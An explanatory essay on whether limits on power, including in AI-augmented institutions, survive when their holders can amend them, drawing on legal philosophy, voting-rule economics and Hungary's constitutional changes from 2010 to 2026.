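# Limits on power in AI-augmented institutions: can they last if the limits themselves can be amended?

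## Why is a limit on power weak if its holders can amend it?

A *limit* is a rule that restricts what the holders of power in an institution may do. For example, a constitution may allow a president only one term, a company's charter may require directors to get shareholders' consent before a merger, and an agency's statute may bar its head from acting without a second signature. Political philosophers call the general idea constitutionalism, the view that government can and should have legal limits on its powers and that its authority depends on observing them.

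Most institutions have an *amendment rule*, which sets who may change other rules and by what procedure. Changing ordinary legislation normally requires a simple majority, meaning more than half the votes. *Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary legislation, usually by requiring a supermajority (a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds), a referendum, a waiting period, or the consent of several separate bodies.

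The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* illustrates the need for entrenchment with an imaginary queen, Regina, who holds every legislative, executive and judicial power except that she may not make laws about religion. If Regina can lift that ban at will, it restrains her only while she agrees with it, and it is doubtful that it binds her at all. If she must first persuade two thirds of her subjects, the ban can more plausibly be called a limit. Böckenförde (2017), in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, quotes the German jurist Dieter Grimm making the same point about elected politicians. If they can change the framework by the procedure they use for everyday decisions within it, a constitution no longer differs from an ordinary law.

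The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin went further, arguing that legal limits on a sovereign make no sense because law is a command and people cannot command themselves. The common reply is that the people as a whole can limit the government without anyone limiting themselves. That works only if those who can change the limit are different from those it restrains. The more these groups overlap, the weaker the limit, and they can come to overlap even if they were separate when the rules were written. This can happen through *capture*, when one person or faction gains control of a body meant to restrain them. A captured body can keep its name, procedures and voting thresholds.

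People who study the risks of AI have taken up this old question because the safeguards they propose are mostly rules that somebody could repeal. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from a non-profit that gives career advice, describes several promising technical safeguards but concedes that people in authority might remove them once they become inconvenient. The worry is greatest for an *AI-augmented institution*, a government body, company or other organisation in which AI systems do much of the work that staff used to do, because existing checks developed when institutions depended on human labour. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which a small group disempowers most people and nobody can any longer contest or reverse its position. If such cases are possible, limits have to constrain people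 before they hold that much power, which the limits cannot do if the likely holders can quickly repeal them.

### A council of ninety

Suppose a state agency uses AI systems to audit firms, assess benefit claims and draft enforcement orders. A council of ninety members makes the agency's rules, including a limit that bars any official from directing the AI systems alone. Changing that limit takes sixty votes. But the sixty-vote requirement is set in a separate clause without the same protection, so a bare majority of forty-six can change it.

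A faction with forty-six seats wants the agency's director, an ally, to command the systems by himself. Repealing the limit that prevents this takes sixty votes, so a motion to repeal it would fail, forty-six to forty-four. The faction therefore moves first to replace "sixty" with "forty-six" in the clause that sets the threshold, and this passes, forty-six to forty-four. It then moves to repeal the limit and succeeds with the same forty-six votes. The faction has broken no rule, and none of its forty-four opponents has changed sides. The sixty-vote threshold could stop only a faction that didn't realize it could lower the threshold first.

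Israel's Basic Law on Jerusalem contains a real example of such a limit. Israel has no single written constitution, and its Basic Laws partly serve as one. The law on Jerusalem forbids the transfer of authority to a foreign body. Since 2018, changing that prohibition has taken 80 of the 120 votes in the Knesset, the parliament, but changing the article that sets the 80-vote requirement takes only 61. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a survey of amendment rules around the world, points out that a majority of 61 could therefore rewrite the article first and then the prohibition. Lawyers call it single entrenchment when a rule is harder to change than the clause that protects it. The survey describes a dispute over the city's status as hard to imagine, so the gap may never matter there.

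Adding a clause to protect the threshold clause would slow the faction down without increasing the number of members it needs. Suppose that, before the faction acts, the council adopts a provision requiring sixty votes to change the threshold clause. Unless the rules set a different threshold for repealing that provision, forty-six votes are enough. The faction now needs three rounds of voting instead of two, because it must repeal the new provision, lower the threshold, and then repeal the limit. A third protecting clause would add a fourth round, but forty-six members would still be enough. In general, let changing the limit take *t*₀ votes, changing the clause that sets *t*₀ take *t*₁ votes, changing the clause that sets *t*₁ take *t*₂, and so on. A faction needs only as many members as the smallest number in that chain, because it can start at the weakest clause and lower each threshold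 in turn until it can repeal the limit. The extra clauses may still be worth having for the delay and publicity they create.

Only a topmost clause that governs its own amendment, and is as hard to change as everything below it, would end the chain. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rule can govern itself in this way. The question matters because the amendment rule determines how every other rule can be changed. *Why Entrench Formal Amendment Rules?* (Albert, 2013) quotes the American constitutional lawyer Akhil Amar, who credits amendment rules with "unsurpassed importance" for that reason.

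A later council might be unable to restore the limit, even though the rules would let it do so with forty-six votes. Suber (1999) argues in *Amendment* that a legislature can repeal a foolish ordinary law the next day, but a foolish change to the basic rules may remove or obstruct the means of correcting it. In the example, a new majority would have to form while one official had sole command of the systems that audit firms and draft enforcement orders, and he might well use them to prevent that.

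### Five ways a limit ends

The faction in the council amended the amendment rule and then the limit itself. Those are two of the five ways a limit can end. The others are reinterpreting the limit, not enforcing it, and replacing the whole constitution.

Power-holders with enough votes can remove a limit by ordinary amendment, and a supermajority requirement stops only factions too small to meet it. In December 2020, the Slovak parliament took away the Constitutional Court's power to review constitutional amendments, which the court had claimed for itself the year before. The change needed three fifths of the 150 members, or 90 votes, and according to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, it got 91.

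People other than would-be autocrats also take the two-step route of amending the amendment rule first. In Michigan, a call for a convention to revise the state constitution used to need a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including those who left that question blank. Several calls failed although most of those who answered the question were in favour. In 1960 voters approved an amendment that dropped this requirement, and in 1961 a call that would have failed under the old rule passed by 23,421 votes. Whether one calls this a reform or an evasion depends on one's view of the old rule, but the same procedure could serve a worse purpose.

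Holders of power can also escape a limit by reinterpreting it, without changing its text. Regina, who may not legislate on religion, could order all shops to close on Sundays and say that her aim is a common day of rest. If she also judges the extent of her own powers, that explanation will succeed. Bishop Hoadly told the English king in a 1717 sermon that whoever has final authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. In the imagined agency, a legal adviser might find that the director does not "direct" the AI systems alone as long as a deputy receives a copy of each instruction.

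Capture makes this route much easier. Ukraine amended its constitution in 2004 to reduce the president's power relative to the prime minister's. Viktor Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010 and appointed four new members to the Constitutional Court, which then held the 2004 amendments unconstitutional and gave the president his powers back. Parliament passed the amendments again only after mass protests, when Yanukovych had fled the country.

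A limit can also fail through non-enforcement, when those in power break a rule that remains on paper and nobody with the means to stop them does so. The constitutions of Chad and the Central African Republic put fundamental rights beyond any amendment, which is the strongest entrenchment a text can offer. Albert calls both documents shams that protect those rights largely for the sake of public relations. But a limit without an outside enforcer is not always empty. New Zealand's courts may not strike down legislation for exceeding constitutional limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parliaments on the British model, which interpret and apply their own limits, typically respect them, so something other than legal enforcement must restrain them.

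Replacing a constitution removes both the limit and the rule for amending it. Some countries, including Spain and Austria, set a higher bar for a total revision than for an ordinary amendment, on the theory that a power to adjust a constitution does not include a power to discard it. But somebody may be able to change that higher bar too. Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, repealed a four-fifths requirement for making a new constitution and then made the constitution of 2011. A coup or a revolution replaces a constitution without following the old one's rules.

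Stricter amendment rules make it harder to change a limit by voting on its text, but they can encourage people to change it in other ways. The United States has adopted only twenty-seven amendments since 1789, ten of them together as the Bill of Rights. Albert (2013), in *The Expressive Function of Constitutional Amendment Rules*, reports that the difficulty of formal amendment has spurred American political actors to find other ways of keeping the constitution current. This informal amendment happens when political norms change or courts reinterpret the text. He adds that the harder a constitution is to amend, the safer a court's interpretation is from reversal by amendment. Raising the threshold from sixty votes to seventy-five therefore also makes it more valuable to control whoever interprets the rule.

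### Why most constitutions allow amendment all the same

The power to amend is dangerous, but very few drafters withhold it. Böckenförde describes amendment provisions as a near-universal feature of contemporary constitutions. Drafters include them for practical reasons. They make mistakes that only experience reveals, and provisions that once worked stop working as technology, the economy, the population and its values change. Legislatures also need a lawful way to answer a court whose reading of the constitution they reject, which Dixon and Holden, in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, describe as a dialogue between the two. And people who cannot change their basic law legally may change it in some other way. George Mason told the convention that drafted the United States constitution in 1787 that amendments would be necessary, and that it was better to provide for them in a regular way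 "than to trust to chance and violence." Some constitutions do place a few provisions beyond amendment, but this binds later generations to judgments that may prove wrong.

A faction can remove a good rule through the same procedure that a later generation would use to repair a bad one. Suber describes an amendment clause as an attempt to have both stability and flexibility, which conflict. In Suber's account, the clause carries some risk of revolution because change is too hard, and some risk that a passing majority will sweep away basic institutions because change is too easy. Böckenförde says drafters must allow changes for the public good while preventing self-interested and partisan ones. But drafters cannot write a procedure that sorts amendments by motive. They can specify only how many people must agree, how long they must wait, and which bodies must consent.

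## Can a rule protect itself against amendment?

The sixty-vote threshold on the council of ninety fell because forty-six members could change the clause that set it. The obvious fix is to add a clause requiring at least sixty votes to change either the threshold or the clause itself. Whether this works is partly a legal question, since at least one philosopher has denied that a rule can govern its own amendment. It also depends on what the members want, because sixty of them may one day prefer a lower threshold.

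### Ross's puzzle

Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, argued in a 1969 article that an amendment rule cannot validly authorise its own replacement by a rule that conflicts with it. Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of a book about the problem, sets the argument out as a deduction. Suppose a constitution provides that an amendment becomes law if, and only if, three quarters of the states ratify it. The states then ratify a proposal to replace that rule with another, under which an amendment becomes law if, and only if, voters approve it at a referendum. The reasoning that makes the new rule valid would run as follows:

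1. An amendment is valid law if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified the referendum rule.
3. Therefore the referendum rule is valid law, and an amendment is valid if and only if voters approve it at a referendum.

Line 1 makes ratification by the states the only way to pass a valid amendment, but line 3 makes a referendum the only way. A deduction with consistent premises is invalid if its conclusion contradicts one of them. Ross thought lawful change consisted of deductions like this one, in which new law gets its authority from existing law, so he concluded that the old amendment rule cannot give the new one its authority. The contradiction does not arise if the states only renumber or reword the rule, so it affects only substantive changes.

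Most people first respond that the two rules cannot conflict because they are never in force at the same time. But on Ross's view the new rule still needs the old one as a premise, and anyone who denies a premise loses whatever they derived from it. John Finnis, another legal philosopher, used the term "transtemporal validation" for the idea that a law can stay valid after the rule that authorised it is repealed. Suber explains that Ross rejected this idea because a deduction does not hold once its premise is denied. Ordinary legal practice seems to support Finnis, since a couple who married under last year's marriage act are still married after parliament replaces the act.

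Taken literally, Ross's argument would make the council's new clause stronger than its drafters intended, since neither sixty members nor all ninety could change it. Ross avoided that result by supposing that every constitution is subject to a higher norm, which nobody enacted and nobody can amend. This norm requires people to obey the authority set up by the amendment rule until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. On this view, the higher norm makes the new amendment rule valid, so the old rule never has to authorise its own replacement.

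Suber objects in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that the only reason to believe in this norm is that Ross's theory needs it, and he borrows Jeremy Bentham's line that hunger is not bread. The norm also stops the regress at an arbitrary point. If changing an amendment rule requires a higher rule, then changing that higher rule could require another one above it, but Ross simply declares that the first unwritten level is unchangeable.

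### Hart, Suber and acceptance

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the argument in a 1964 essay. He replied that enacting a norm is not a deductive inference, so it is unclear how a principle of logic applies to it. When a chess club votes to move its meetings from Monday to Tuesday, it does not deduce the new rule from the old one. Hart traced the authority of law to social practice. Officials share tests for what counts as law, and those tests have authority because officials and the public accept them. Sometimes acceptance comes only afterwards, as when a court settles a constitutional question that nobody foresaw. Hart wrote that in such cases "all that succeeds is success," since the court's power to settle the question may depend on whether people go along with the ruling.

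Ross also thought that a sentence referring to itself is meaningless, because anyone who tries to work out what "this very statement is false" is about gets only the same words back. This objection would apply directly to the council's repair, since the new clause mentions itself. Hart answered that a provision such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" also refers to other things, which give it a definite content. Ross later narrowed his objection to exclude such sentences, and it has little force against real amendment clauses.

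Suber accepts more of Ross's logic than Hart did. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber (1990) concludes that self-amendment may well be a real contradiction but is lawful anyway. His evidence is mostly American. Forty-seven states, including Michigan in 1960, had used their constitutional amendment procedures to change those same procedures, many of them more than once. No court had struck down any of these changes, and no losing party had ever argued that one was contradictory, although opponents had every incentive to try any argument they could find.

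Suber also argues that Ross's picture of law implies that no law is valid. If every valid law must follow from earlier valid law, each one needs an infinite series of earlier laws, which no law has. The chain therefore has to begin with something not deduced from earlier law. Suber thinks it begins with acceptance by the people and the officials of the system, and that this acceptance can authorise any rule directly. He compares a constitution to a contract with a clause forbidding its revocation. The parties can revoke that clause by agreement, because their agreement gave the contract its force.

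A follower of Ross could reply that Suber assumes what he needs to prove, namely that practice decides what is valid. Suber concedes that each side begs the question against the other. But his account fits what courts do, and it doesn't require belief in an unwritten norm.

The account is less reassuring for someone who wants to protect a limit. If acceptance can validate an amendment that contradicts the rule that authorized it, then it can also validate one that ignores the required procedure, as Suber acknowledges. The council's new clause requires sixty votes to repeal, but if the forty-six members declare it repealed, and the judges, the staff and the director all act as though it were, then on this theory it is repealed. The clause is protected only if people insist on the sixty votes.

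### Trethowan and double entrenchment

The best-known case in which judges enforced such a rule comes from New South Wales. In 1929 its conservative government feared that a future Labor government would abolish the Legislative Council, the appointed upper house of the state parliament, as Labor had abolished Queensland's in 1922. The New South Wales parliament therefore added section 7A to the state's constitution act. It required voters to approve any bill abolishing the Council at a referendum before the bill could be presented for royal assent, and it applied the same requirement to any bill repealing section 7A.

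That last provision makes this *double entrenchment*, in which the protecting clause is at least as hard to change as the rule it protects. Israel's Basic Law on Jerusalem has only single entrenchment. Without that provision, a new government could have repealed section 7A first and then abolished the Council without asking the voters. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* uses the term self-entrenchment for protection that comes from words within the protected text.

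Labor won the 1930 election under Jack Lang. Both houses passed a bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the Council, and the government planned to present them for assent without a referendum. Arthur Trethowan and other members of the Council sued, and the state's Supreme Court granted an injunction. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*, the High Court of Australia upheld the injunction in 1931 by three judges to two, and the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, agreed in 1932. When the state finally held a referendum in 1961, voters rejected abolition.

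The judges held that section 7A was binding because of the Colonial Laws Validity Act, which the British parliament had passed in 1865, and not merely because of the section's own wording. That act let colonial legislatures make laws about their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they passed them in the "manner and form" that existing law required. The required manner and form included a referendum, so a bill passed without one was not a law. New South Wales could not repeal the British act. In effect the state had a written version of Ross's higher norm, under which judges had to respect the current lawmaking procedure until somebody changed it by that same procedure. Unlike Ross's norm, the act came from a legislature that could have amended it.

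### Can a parliament bind its successors?

The British parliament had no such statute above it, and whether it could protect a rule in the same way is an older dispute that is still unsettled. On the orthodox view, associated with the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, no parliament can bind its successors, because a parliament that can make any law can repeal whatever an earlier one tried to protect. An English judge applied this view in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* in 1934, saying that parliament cannot bind itself on the form that later legislation must take. Dicey did think that parliament could abdicate by handing all its power to another body, but that body could not bind itself either.

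Hart distinguished two meanings of unlimited lawmaking power. *Continuing* power is the power to make any law at every moment, so a parliament that has it cannot give any of it away. *Self-embracing* power includes the power to reduce itself permanently. A parliament with continuing power can never bind its successors, while one with self-embracing power can do so but cannot then undo it. Because each kind excludes something the other permits, no wording can give a parliament both. On Hart's theory, which kind a parliament has depends on what its officials accept, so the question may have no answer until a case forces one. Suber shows that the distinction also applies to amendment clauses. A clause with continuing power may be used to renumber a constitution's articles but not to weaken itself irrevocably.

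Many lawyers since the 1930s have preferred the more modest view that a parliament which requires a referendum on a subject has only changed the definition of who makes the law on it. Parliament has given up no power, because the houses and the voters together can still pass any law they like. Owen Dixon, one of the majority judges in *Trethowan*, suggested that even the British parliament might be bound in this way. In a 2005 House of Lords case about the ban on hunting with dogs, Baroness Hale remarked that a parliament able to do anything could presumably redesign itself. Neither remark decided a case about British legislation that protects itself, so the point remains open.

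The line between procedure and substance is hard to draw. A referendum is clearly a procedure, but a requirement that ninety-nine per cent of members agree is a procedure only in its wording, because in practice it forbids the change. In *West Lakes v South Australia* (1980), an Australian judge thought that at some point a special majority would amount to taking powers away from parliament. There is also a democratic objection that if a bare majority can entrench its own preferences, every outgoing government has a reason to try. In *Trethowan*, for example, the parliament of 1929 had needed no referendum to impose a referendum requirement on its successors.

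This objection is weaker when the vote to entrench a rule meets the threshold that the rule sets for amending it. If sixty of the ninety council members adopt the sixty-vote clause, they hold their successors only to a threshold they met themselves.

### A threshold that survives a vote on itself

Double entrenchment does not stop sixty members who want to change the threshold. In *Choosing How to Choose*, the economists Barbera and Jackson (2000) asked which voting rules would survive if their users could vote to replace them. They call a threshold *self-stable* if no other threshold can defeat it in a vote taken under the existing one. That is, a threshold of *s* votes is self-stable if, for every alternative *s*′, fewer than *s* voters prefer *s*′ to *s*.

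In this example, five of nine voters would most like decisions to need seven votes, and the other four would most like them to need five. Each voter likes a threshold less the further it is from her favourite. The table shows what happens if somebody proposes the best-supported alternative to each threshold.

| Threshold in force | Best-supported alternative | Votes for the alternative | Votes needed | Outcome |
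|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | The voters replace it |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | It survives |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 | It survives |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | The voters replace it |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 | The voters replace it |

If the threshold is five, the five voters who want seven have just enough votes to adopt it. Once they do, the other four cannot bring five back. A threshold of six also survives, though it is nobody's first choice, because neither group has the six votes needed to change it. The threshold a society ends up with therefore depends partly on its starting threshold.

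This example takes the preferences as given. Barbera and Jackson derive them from each voter's chance of wanting change when a decision comes up. Voters choose the threshold before they know which side they will be on, and each wants to maximise the chance that her side wins. In one of their examples, four cautious voters each have a one per cent chance of supporting change and six eager voters each have a ninety-nine per cent chance. If exactly three people support a change, they are almost certainly all eager voters, so an eager voter has slightly less than an even chance of being among them and would rather the change failed. If four people support it, her chance is close to two thirds and she would rather it passed. Her favourite threshold is therefore four. By the same reasoning, a cautious voter's favourite is eight.

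Only thresholds of seven and eight votes are self-stable in this society of ten voters. At five, or at a simple majority of six, the eager voters have enough votes to lower the threshold to four. The cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it again.

If all voters have the same chance of wanting change, simple majority is self-stable, and with an odd number of voters it is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even in a conservative society where each voter has only a one per cent chance of wanting change. A voter who is no different from anyone else is more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller one, whichever side that is, so she wants the larger group to win.

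### When no threshold is self-stable

A society with two kinds of voter, like the one above, always has at least one self-stable threshold, but a society with three kinds may have none. Barbera and Jackson describe five voters, three of whom prefer a threshold of two votes, one a threshold of three, and one a threshold of four. If the threshold is four, four voters support lowering it to three. Once it is three, three voters support lowering it to two. The other two voters then have enough votes to raise it back to three, so the society can switch between two and three indefinitely.

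Failures like this affect fewer than half of the possible societies. Barbera and Jackson show that if a society has no self-stable threshold, its mirror image, in which each voter's chance of wanting change becomes her chance of opposing it, does have one. The failures also occur only if the rules allow a minority to change things. If the rules exclude thresholds below a majority, the median voter's favourite among the rest is always self-stable, because neither those who want a higher threshold nor those who want a lower one form the majority needed to change it.

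Many constitutions set one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barbera and Jackson write this as a pair (*s*, *S*), where *S* is the number of votes needed to change *s*. The pair is self-stable if no other threshold would win *S* votes against *s*. Every society has at least one self-stable pair, because simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for changing the threshold, is self-stable for any set of voters. Simple majority gives the highest total expected satisfaction, so any change that helps some voters must hurt at least one other, who can veto it. A pair is also self-stable if *s* is the median voter's favourite threshold and *S* is at least a majority.

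The common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for changing the rule has no such guarantee. In a society of five cautious and eleven eager voters, with the same chances as before, the eleven would prefer a threshold of six to the majority threshold of nine. They have enough votes to change it, since two thirds of sixteen, rounded up, is eleven. The combination survives if at least a third of the voters don't want to raise the ordinary threshold and at least a third don't want to lower it. A two-thirds rule is therefore weakest when one large group shares an interest in changing the threshold, which is also when a minority most needs protection.

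### Why the faction needed the weaker clause

The same framework explains the manoeuvre on the council of ninety. Suppose one threshold governs both a decision and changes to the threshold itself, and members already know how they will vote on the decision. If the decision's supporters have enough votes, they win and have no reason to change the threshold. If they have too few, they would like to lower it, but everyone else votes against that too, so they fall short by the same number. A faction of forty-six could not have succeeded if both votes had required sixty, so it needed the weaker clause.

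Barbera and Jackson give a real example from California, where school bond measures used to need two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, less than either the old threshold or the new one.

Their results for pairs of thresholds rely on double entrenchment, because in their model *S* in effect governs changes to itself as well.

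### Fear of what comes next

A voter in Barbera and Jackson's model compares two thresholds and picks the better one, without considering what the new rule would lead to. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin focus on those consequences in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model a society can move between several arrangements, each of which determines who can choose the next. A group with enough power to make a change may decline to do so, even if it would prefer the result, because the change would hand power to somebody who would then go further.

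They illustrate this with a monarchy in which an elite holds power under absolutism. The elite would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, in which the middle class has secure rights and the economy does better. But the middle class would then have the power to introduce democracy, which is the elite's worst outcome and the middle class's best.

We can find which arrangements last by reasoning backward from the end. Democracy lasts because the people who hold power in it like it best. Those who hold power in a constitutional monarchy also prefer democracy and can get it, so constitutional monarchy does not last. The elite's only lasting options are therefore absolutism and democracy, and it keeps absolutism. In general, an arrangement lasts if no group with the power to leave it prefers another arrangement that would itself last.

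The result depends on how patient the elite is. Suppose it gets 5 units a year under absolutism, 8 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy, and that constitutional monarchy would last one year before becoming a democracy. If the elite values next year's income at a fraction β of this year's, keeping absolutism is worth 5/(1 − β) and changing to constitutional monarchy is worth 8 + 2β/(1 − β). Keeping absolutism is better when β is greater than one half. A less patient elite prefers to change, because it values the extra income in the first year more than the income it loses later. A ruler who expects to leave office soon may make the same calculation.

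On the council, this kind of fear could protect the limit even from a group large enough to repeal it. Suppose sixty-five members, enough for repeal, would like the director to command the AI systems alone during emergencies because getting a second signature takes time. But the director would decide when an emergency began and ended, and could use the systems to make his powers permanent, which most of the sixty-five would hate. If they foresee this, they will not repeal the limit.

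The same reasoning can protect a bad arrangement, as it does in the monarchy. Once the director has permanent command, he might share some of it in return for more cooperation from the staff. But he will refuse if he expects sharing a little to let others take the rest.

### Changed minds and disobeyed votes

Neither pair of results shows how long a rule will last once preferences change. Barbera and Jackson expect a self-stable constitution to last only while a society's views have some continuity. In the nine-voter example, a threshold of six falls once two of the five voters who favour seven switch to favouring five, because six voters then want to lower it. A threshold of seven lasts until three of them switch. The extra vote gives some protection against changes of opinion, but an election that replaces three of the nine voters could end that protection at once.

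Barbera and Jackson also hold the set of voters fixed, whereas a government that lacks the votes can sometimes appoint more voters, as South Africa's did when it enlarged its Senate in the 1950s. In deriving preferences, they treat each voter's support for change as independent of the others', although members of a disciplined party vote together. They warn that some kinds of correlation, though not all, would break the ordering of preferences on which their proofs depend. They suggest testing their predictions on roll-call votes about the rules of the United States Senate, but their work is wholly theoretical.

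Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model assumes that people know what each arrangement is worth to them and who will hold power in it. Fear of a third arrangement can't restrain people who don't foresee it. The sixty-five council members may trust the director or expect to control him, and they would discover their mistake only after he had the systems. The economists' later paper, *Political Economy in a Changing World* (2015), adds shocks that shift power and preferences. It lets people anticipate such changes, but somebody must still specify the possible shocks in advance.

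Both theories also assume that a vote decides what happens, or at least that those with the power to choose an arrangement get the one they choose. In Barbera and Jackson's model, nobody who loses a vote on the threshold acts as if they had won. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's framework can count soldiers as well as voters among those with power, but the modeller must specify who can prevail under each arrangement before the analysis begins. In New South Wales, Lang's government obeyed the injunction and appealed, but section 7A could not have forced it to do so. If ministers had defied the injunction, civil servants would have had to choose between them and the judges, and their choice would have depended on the likely consequences of disobedience for each side.

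## How have supermajority requirements been met, lowered or avoided?

A government that wants to get past a supermajority rule may win the required votes. If it can't, it may lower the number it needs, change who casts them, or find a procedure that the rule doesn't cover. With these options, it rarely has to defy a court, as Lang might have done.

### Hungary's four-fifths rule

In Hungary's April 2010 election, Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 per cent of the votes for party lists. They also won nearly all of the 176 single-member districts, which gave them 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, or 68 per cent. That was enough to amend the constitution, which required the votes of two thirds of all members, or 258.

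In the mid-1990s, a coalition of Socialists and liberals held 72 per cent of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to write a new constitution alone. To reassure the other parties, it added a rule that, according to *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018), required a four-fifths majority for the decision on preparing a new constitution. That came to 309 votes, 46 more than Fidesz had in 2010.

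But the four-fifths rule did not apply to its own repeal. Two thirds of the members could delete it like any other clause, and in July 2010 Fidesz did so. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44, while the Socialists and a green party stayed away. The faction on the council of ninety took the same two steps. Under double entrenchment, repealing the rule would also have required four fifths, and Fidesz was 46 votes short of that.

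Fidesz had meanwhile been amending the old constitution too. Kovács and Tóth report in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* that parliament changed it ten times within half a year, and that these changes reduced the Constitutional Court's powers.

### Laws meant to bind the next government

Since the end of communism, Hungary has required a two-thirds vote for statutes on certain constitutional matters, such as elections, the courts and citizenship. The original aim was to make the parties compromise, according to the legal scholar Beáta Bakó in *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Fidesz renamed these statutes "cardinal laws" and added policy subjects such as pensions, migration and some taxes. Gizińska puts the total at about 35 areas in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (2026). A later government with an ordinary majority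 could not have changed Fidesz's policy in any of them.

Fidesz also protected its appointees. Bánkuti and colleagues wrote in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* that, after two years in power, Fidesz had given itself as much freedom to act as possible while placing loyalists in long-term posts with vetoes over what future governments might do. The three-member Fiscal Council held one such veto. Parliament needed its approval to adopt a budget, and the council could refuse if the budget would push public debt above half of national income, or raise it further once it was above that level. If parliament had passed no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it. As Gizińska points out, Fidesz's appointees could therefore have blocked a new government's budget and brought about an election.

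Fidesz also changed the electoral system. It abolished the second round of voting in the districts, so a candidate could win with less than half the vote, and gave parties extra list votes when their candidates won. It cut parliament to 199 seats, so a two-thirds majority required 133.

| Election | Largest party | Share of list votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 263 of 386 | 68% |
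| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 135 of 199 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 141 of 199 | 71% |

In 2014, Fidesz won less than half the vote but exactly the two thirds of seats it needed to amend the constitution alone. A two-thirds rule makes parties compromise only when no party can reach two thirds by itself. Bakó argues that Fidesz understood this, since it left the thresholds unchanged and used its own two-thirds majority to ignore the opposition.

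### When the other side won two thirds

In April 2026 Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 seats under electoral rules that Fidesz had written. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, calls the result a mirror image of 2022, with only the party names changed. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have needed votes from another party to change any cardinal law.

On 15 June the new majority in parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting all service since May 1990, which bars Viktor Orbán from returning to the post. The vote was 135 to 50, with six abstentions, according to Brussels Signal's *Magyar bars Orban return with eight year limit on prime ministers* (2026). On 13 July parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the sitting, according to 24.hu's *Véget ér Sulyok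 Tamás államfői megbízatása* (2026).

One sentence in that amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024 for five years. Another provision restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president, Péter Polt. A third barred people from standing for parliament again if they had served twelve years there or been elected three times. That rule excludes 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election.

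Sulyok had to sign the amendment that removed him, and could refer it to the Constitutional Court only for procedural defects. Magyar announced that if Sulyok referred it, the government would begin proceedings to remove him, during which the speaker of parliament could sign in his place. Sulyok signed on 18 July. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office*, he said that he had no choice because the text respected the letter of the law, but that it openly violated the rule of law.

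The amendment also shortened the list of cardinal laws. According to 24.hu's *Bizottságok, MNB, nemzeti lobogó* (2026), the first draft would have released eleven subjects from the two-thirds rule, including pensions, the central bank and the use of the national flag. Tisza's members restored the rule for farmland and state assets in committee, according to Origo's *Alaptörvény* (2026), although Gizińska lists both among the subjects released. The law firm CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) lists the pension system, freedom-of-information bodies, and some operations of the central bank and the audit office among the subjects that an ordinary majority can now regulate.

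Tisza gained little immediate power from this change, because it already had two thirds. The change benefits later governments that don't, one of which might be led by Fidesz. Elsewhere in the amendment, Tisza gave up some power. It let the Constitutional Court's judges choose their own president again and restored the power Fidesz had restricted, to review tax and budget laws. But it also abolished the Fiscal Council's veto, which removed an obstacle to its own budgets.

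Lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation that had long criticised Fidesz, had mixed views of the result. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) accept that Sulyok's failures in his constitutional role were serious enough to justify removing him. They object that the government gave the public five days to comment and hardly explained why it had chosen this method. They consider the limit on members' terms the worst part, because it falls mainly on the opposition and has little to do with restoring the rule of law. Gizińska reports a broader worry among human rights groups that any later government with a two-thirds majority can now cite the amendment as a precedent for cutting short the term of an official it dislikes.

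### A shield that changed hands

Opponents of the new amendments petitioned the Constitutional Court, most of whose members owed their seats to Fidesz. The court rejected the petitions in August 2026 because of a restriction that Fidesz had introduced.

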